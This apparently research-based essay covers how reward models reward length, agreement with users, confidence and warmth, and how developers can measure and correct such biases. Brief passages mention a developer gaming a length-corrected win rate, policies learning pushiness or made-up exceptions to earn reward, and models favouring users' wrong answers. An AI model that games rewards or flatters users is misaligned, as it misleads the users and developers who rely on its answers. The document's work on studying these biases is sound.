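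The correction also brought the judge's ranking of 38 models closer to Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07) and Arena's voters also favour long answers. At most, it suggests that the judge valued length more than voters did, not that voters were wrong to value it. There is also some evidence that this kind of correction goes too far, because concise answers scored far higher under it than they did with the people in Hu and colleagues' study.

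A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the competing answers and about as long. The model's raw win rate was 3.7%, but the formula attributed the losses to the answers' shortness and raised the rate to 25.9%. A safeguard against attributing too much to length reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

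### Changing one feature and nothing else

A developer can avoid some of these problems by asking a language model to rewrite an answer, changing only one feature, and then scoring both versions with the reward model. But rewriters change other things too. GPT-4o, for example, tends to correct typos without being asked.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, get around this by rewriting each answer twice. To test the effect of length on a long answer, the rewriter shortens it and then lengthens the shortened version. The researchers ignore the original's score and compare the two rewrites:

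$$\text{effect of length} = \text{average of } \big[R(\text{shortened, then lengthened}) - R(\text{shortened})\big]$$

$R$ is the reward model's score. Short answers go through the same process in reverse. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling, and the effect of that correction on the score cancels out.

The researchers tested the method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One misspelled review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two scores would wrongly suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but kept the corrected spelling, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.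 Across all the reviews, the double rewrite continued to show almost no effect as the researchers added more typos, while the simpler methods became increasingly wrong.

When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That may be too strong, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared rewrites with each other and still found that reward models scored the longer one higher. But Reber and colleagues' result is a good reason to distrust any estimate of length's effect based on answers that differ in more than length.

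The double rewrite works only if the rewriter's unwanted changes are about the same in both directions. This is plausible for typos but less so for length, because a rewriter tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. Someone has to check that the two versions make the same claims. The method also measures what a reward model rewards, which is not necessarily what it should reward. To find out what it should reward, developers need to show the same pairs to people who can judge them well, or use questions with known answers.

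School mathematics problems are useful for testing length bias because a solution can get much longer and still be right. Fein and colleagues had a Llama model write right solutions averaging 171 words, wrong ones averaging 184, and expanded versions of the right ones averaging 477. A reward model with no length bias should choose the right solution over the wrong one equally often, whether the right one is concise or expanded. The oldest of their five reward models chose the right solution more often when it was expanded. Several newer ones chose it less often when it was expanded, and sometimes picked a short wrong solution over a long right one. The developers of these newer models had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Adding a length penalty to one of these newer models would probably make its bias worse.

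The same researchers tested agreement with the user, using only questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. The method that had removed the preference against hedging couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right. Developers probably can't just subtract the effect of agreement, so they have to check whether the user is right.

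Developers can also train reward models on matched pairs. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used some pairs with similar content but different lengths, and others with similar lengths but different content. The trained reward model showed less length bias, and policies trained with it wrote more concisely. The pairs of similar length matter because a reward model trained only on the other pairs could learn to ignore length without getting better at judging content.

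### Letting the request set the length

A matched pair shows the effect of length on one request, but the right length varies between requests. Bu and colleagues built a reward model that allows for this. It produces one score for quality and another for length, along with a weight $w$ that depends on the request:

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality score} + w(\text{request}) \times \text{length score}$$

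Suppose a long answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.8 for length, and a short one scores 1.2 and 0.2. If the length score has a weight $w$ of 0.5, the long answer wins by 1.4 to 1.3. If $w$ is zero, the short one wins. The researchers train the length score to track the number of tokens and the quality score not to.

They compared this model with an ordinary reward model and two earlier corrections, using the web answers that Singhal and colleagues also studied. One correction balances the training data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. The other, called Odin, also learns separate scores for quality and length, but discards the length score.

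| Reward model | Agreement with raters | Correlation between score and length | Errors when raters chose the longer answer | Errors when raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weight set by request | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both earlier corrections removed the link with length but matched raters' judgments less often. The model with a weight for each request also had almost no overall link with length, yet it matched raters' judgments slightly more often than the ordinary model. This is consistent with raters wanting long answers to some requests and short answers to others.

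However, the new model beat the ordinary model by only one percentage point. In four more tests, on two other datasets and two other base models, it beat both earlier corrections every time but beat the ordinary model only once.

Bu and colleagues also trained policies with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the ordinarily trained policy. Bu and colleagues' own policy won 37% of comparisons, lost 28% and tied the rest. Its answers averaged 228 tokens and the ordinary policy's averaged 261, so a bias toward longer answers can't explain the result. Such a bias might help explain why the policy trained on balanced data lost 45% of its comparisons and won 25%, since its answers averaged only 125 tokens.

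The researchers labeled a request "length-sensitive" if raters had chosen the longer of two answers, and "length-neutral" if raters had chosen the shorter one. The label didn't depend on what the request asked for, so if a hurried rater had picked a padded answer to a simple question, the researchers would have labeled that question length-sensitive. The experiment shows that a flexible weight can predict raters' choices better than a flat correction does, but not that the raters chose the better answers.

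Another analysis partly addresses this by comparing different kinds of question. The researchers lengthened and shortened answers to questions about academic life, cooking, baking and the law, and measured how much this changed each reward model's accuracy. The model with the flexible weight relied more on length in categories where length was more closely tied to people's ratings. But this analysis, too, used people's ratings as the standard.

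Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, turn the comparison around. An ordinary reward model compares two answers to one request. They compare two requests for the same answer:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid y) = \frac{e^{r(x_1,\,y)}}{e^{r(x_1,\,y)} + e^{r(x_2,\,y)}}$$

Suppose $y$ is a 150-word answer about pensions. The reward model's score $r$ should be higher when $y$ responds to the request $x_1$, "Explain how pensions work", than when it responds to $x_2$, "Explain how pensions work in under 50 words". The answer is the same in both cases, so neither its length nor its facts can account for a difference in the score. The reward model has to learn whether the length suits the request.

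The researchers report that this made reward models more accurate than earlier corrections did, and that policies trained in a similar way wrote better and shorter answers. They had first trained ordinary reward models on requests with length limits, but those models quickly learned the limits and often neglected answer quality.

The method depends on requests that state a length, and most people don't state one. A reward model that correctly penalizes a 150-word answer when the limit is 50 words may still reward the wrong length when a worried tenant sets no limit. A developer could perhaps use the same idea for tone by comparing "Be blunt with me" with "Be gentle with me", but it wouldn't work for confidence, because asking for certainty doesn't make an answer more certain.

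### Asking raters what suits the user

Raters usually say which answer they prefer. Developers could instead ask which one is more appropriate for the person who asked, and give raters the time, expertise or tools to find out. The available evidence suggests that having raters check the answers matters more than how developers word the question to them.

Wu and Aji's ratings allow a rough estimate of how heavily different judges weighted length and accuracy. The table shows how far an answer's rating fell below that of the correct 100-word answer when it was half as long, or when it had three major errors.

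| Judges | Points lost for half the length | Points lost for three major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 121 | 66 |
| Experts | 133 | 270 |
| GPT-4 | 386 | 621 |
| Claude-1 | 268 | 341 |

The crowd workers penalized halving an answer's length nearly twice as much as adding three major errors, while the experts penalized it half as much as the errors. Both groups penalized short answers about equally, so better raters may still care about length but care much more about accuracy. These figures are rough because the experts judged only 200 comparisons. The experts also differed from the crowd workers in education and time spent, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

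Asking separate questions helped only judges who could already see the errors. Wu and Aji found that it significantly improved judge models' evaluations but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations. People who haven't checked an answer mostly guess when asked whether it is accurate.

Sah and colleagues' experiments with advisers showed that checking advice also affects how much weight people give to confidence. So a developer who wants raters to stop rewarding bluffing should give them the right answers or good sources. Telling them to ignore tone probably won't be enough.

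Who the rater is may matter more for warmth. A bystander is probably harder to flatter than the user, but can only guess whether a sympathetic sentence would comfort the user. Experts also have their own tastes, and a busy doctor might dismiss a sentence as waffle even though a patient would be glad to read it. Asking raters what is appropriate is also vaguer than asking what they prefer, so they need to know what the user was trying to do.

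A developer could separate these effects by showing the same pairs of answers to four groups of raters. Two groups would say which answer they like better, and two would say which suits the user better. For each question, one of the two groups would also see a list of checked facts beside the answers. If adding the list changes raters' choices far more than changing the question does, the developer should spend the money on fact-checking.

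### Finding out what happened to the user

Even careful raters are predicting whether an answer will help. A developer can also randomly assign users to get answers with or without a feature, then measure whether the users end up right, feel better or can do what they set out to do.

The results can contradict the ratings, as they did for the sycophantic replies that Cheng and colleagues' participants rated so highly.

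Such trials need a lot of people. Suppose a feature raises the share of users who end up right from 60% to 65%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level needs about 1,500 people in each group. Running one for every feature and kind of request would be impractical, so trials are best used to confirm the most important decisions.

Developers also have to choose what to measure, and a model can exploit a poor choice. If they reward a chatbot whenever the user acts on its advice, it may learn to be pushy. Legal and medical outcomes can take months to appear, and by then many other things have influenced them.

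### A procedure

Since the cheap tests are the least conclusive, it makes sense to begin with them and use the expensive ones on whatever is left:

1. Use regression on existing votes to see which features sway raters. A large effect is a reason to investigate and shouldn't change the reward yet.
2. Make pairs that differ only in one of those features, check that they make the same claims, and show them to raters who have the facts in front of them. If these raters prefer the version with the feature, it is probably part of quality.
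3. If they have no such preference, work out what the feature usually accompanies, such as useful facts, and reward that directly.
4. Repeat this for different kinds of request and let the reward vary with them.
5. Use double rewriting to check that the reward model values the feature about as much as the careful raters do.
6. Train a policy, compare its new answers with its old ones, and look for faults that the change may have introduced. Where the stakes are high, run a trial with users.

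If the reward model gives weight to a feature that deserves none, retraining it is probably better than subtracting a penalty. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) found that two ways of training a reward model to be less sensitive to length both did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

A tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit to pay for repainting. One answer is 150 words long and another is 600. The longer one explains the general rule, an exception for unusual damage, the evidence she needs and a 30-day deadline for objecting. It also includes a summary and two paragraphs on the history of tenancy law.

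Voters would probably choose the longer of two answers to a tenant's question about her deposit, and a regression would attribute some of that answer's success to its length. A housing lawyer who compared versions with different parts removed might find that the history and summary add nothing, but that leaving out the deadline could cost the tenant her deposit. In that case, length is evidence of quality but not part of it, so the developer should reward correct and relevant points.

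Suppose the long answer has twelve such points and one error, while the short answer has four points and no errors. If each good point adds 1 to the score and each error subtracts 5, the long answer scores 7 and the short one scores 4. Cutting the history leaves the long answer's score at 7, so padding earns nothing. But if the error is in the deadline, a penalty of 5 is far too low, and the lawyer should set the penalty according to what the tenant stands to lose.

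After training, the developer should check whether the policy has started producing made-up exceptions that earn more points. The developer could then run a trial and ask tenants what they would do next and by what date. If a tenant writes "Just tell me yes or no", the history is still useless and most of the other points can wait, but the answer should probably include the deadline.

A woman asks whether antibiotics will cure her cold, and the chatbot replies, "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses." A man describes a mole that has changed shape, and the chatbot replies, "It's harmless." Both answers sound certain, but the chatbot has good grounds only for the first.

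To test how a reward model treats confidence, the developer needs medical questions with known answers, and should check that the model scores direct wording higher when an answer is right and hedged wording higher when it is wrong. Matched pairs don't help much with this, because adding "probably" changes the claim. Raters should be doctors, or people who can see a doctor's verdict.

A scoring rule can then show when flat wording deserves reward. Suppose readers take a flat statement to mean 99% confidence. On questions like the one about colds, where the chatbot is right 99% of the time, flat wording has an average Brier score of 0.99, while claiming 80% confidence would score 0.95. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time on questions like the one about the mole, flat wording scores 0.80 on them and claiming 80% confidence scores 0.84.

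A man who describes a suspicious mole still needs to know what to do, even if the model can't diagnose it. The answer "I can't tell from a description, but a doctor should look at it this week" admits doubt about the diagnosis while giving clear advice. Raters should score the diagnosis and the advice separately, because otherwise a reward for admitting doubt could teach the policy to be vague about both. The evaluation should measure whether people with suspicious moles see a doctor and people with colds stop asking for antibiotics.

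A man writes that his mother died last week and asks how to close her bank account. He gets a warm reply that begins "I'm so sorry about your mother" and then lists the documents he needs, and a second reply that gives only the list.

A matched pair works well here because the condolence doesn't change the instructions. People who have lost a parent can say which reply they would have preferred, and someone who works at a bank can check the list. If the bereaved people prefer the reply with the condolence, the condolence is part of quality here, and the developer can reward it directly. The reward should still depend on the request. If the man comes back ten minutes later to ask when the branch opens, a second condolence would probably be tiresome.

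Suppose he adds that he should have made her see a doctor sooner. "There was nothing you could have done" and "Many people ask themselves that after a death" are both kind replies, but the chatbot can't verify the first, while the second makes no claim about his mother. He might well give either reply a thumbs-up, so the reward can't depend on his approval alone.

The developer should also test the trained policy on practical questions from grieving users, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm increased their errors more when users were sad. Volunteers could try to follow the bank instructions and report whether they succeeded. The developer would find it harder to learn whether the condolence was any comfort a week later, because following up with people who have just lost a parent would be intrusive. It may have to settle for the judgement of people whose loss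 is less recent.
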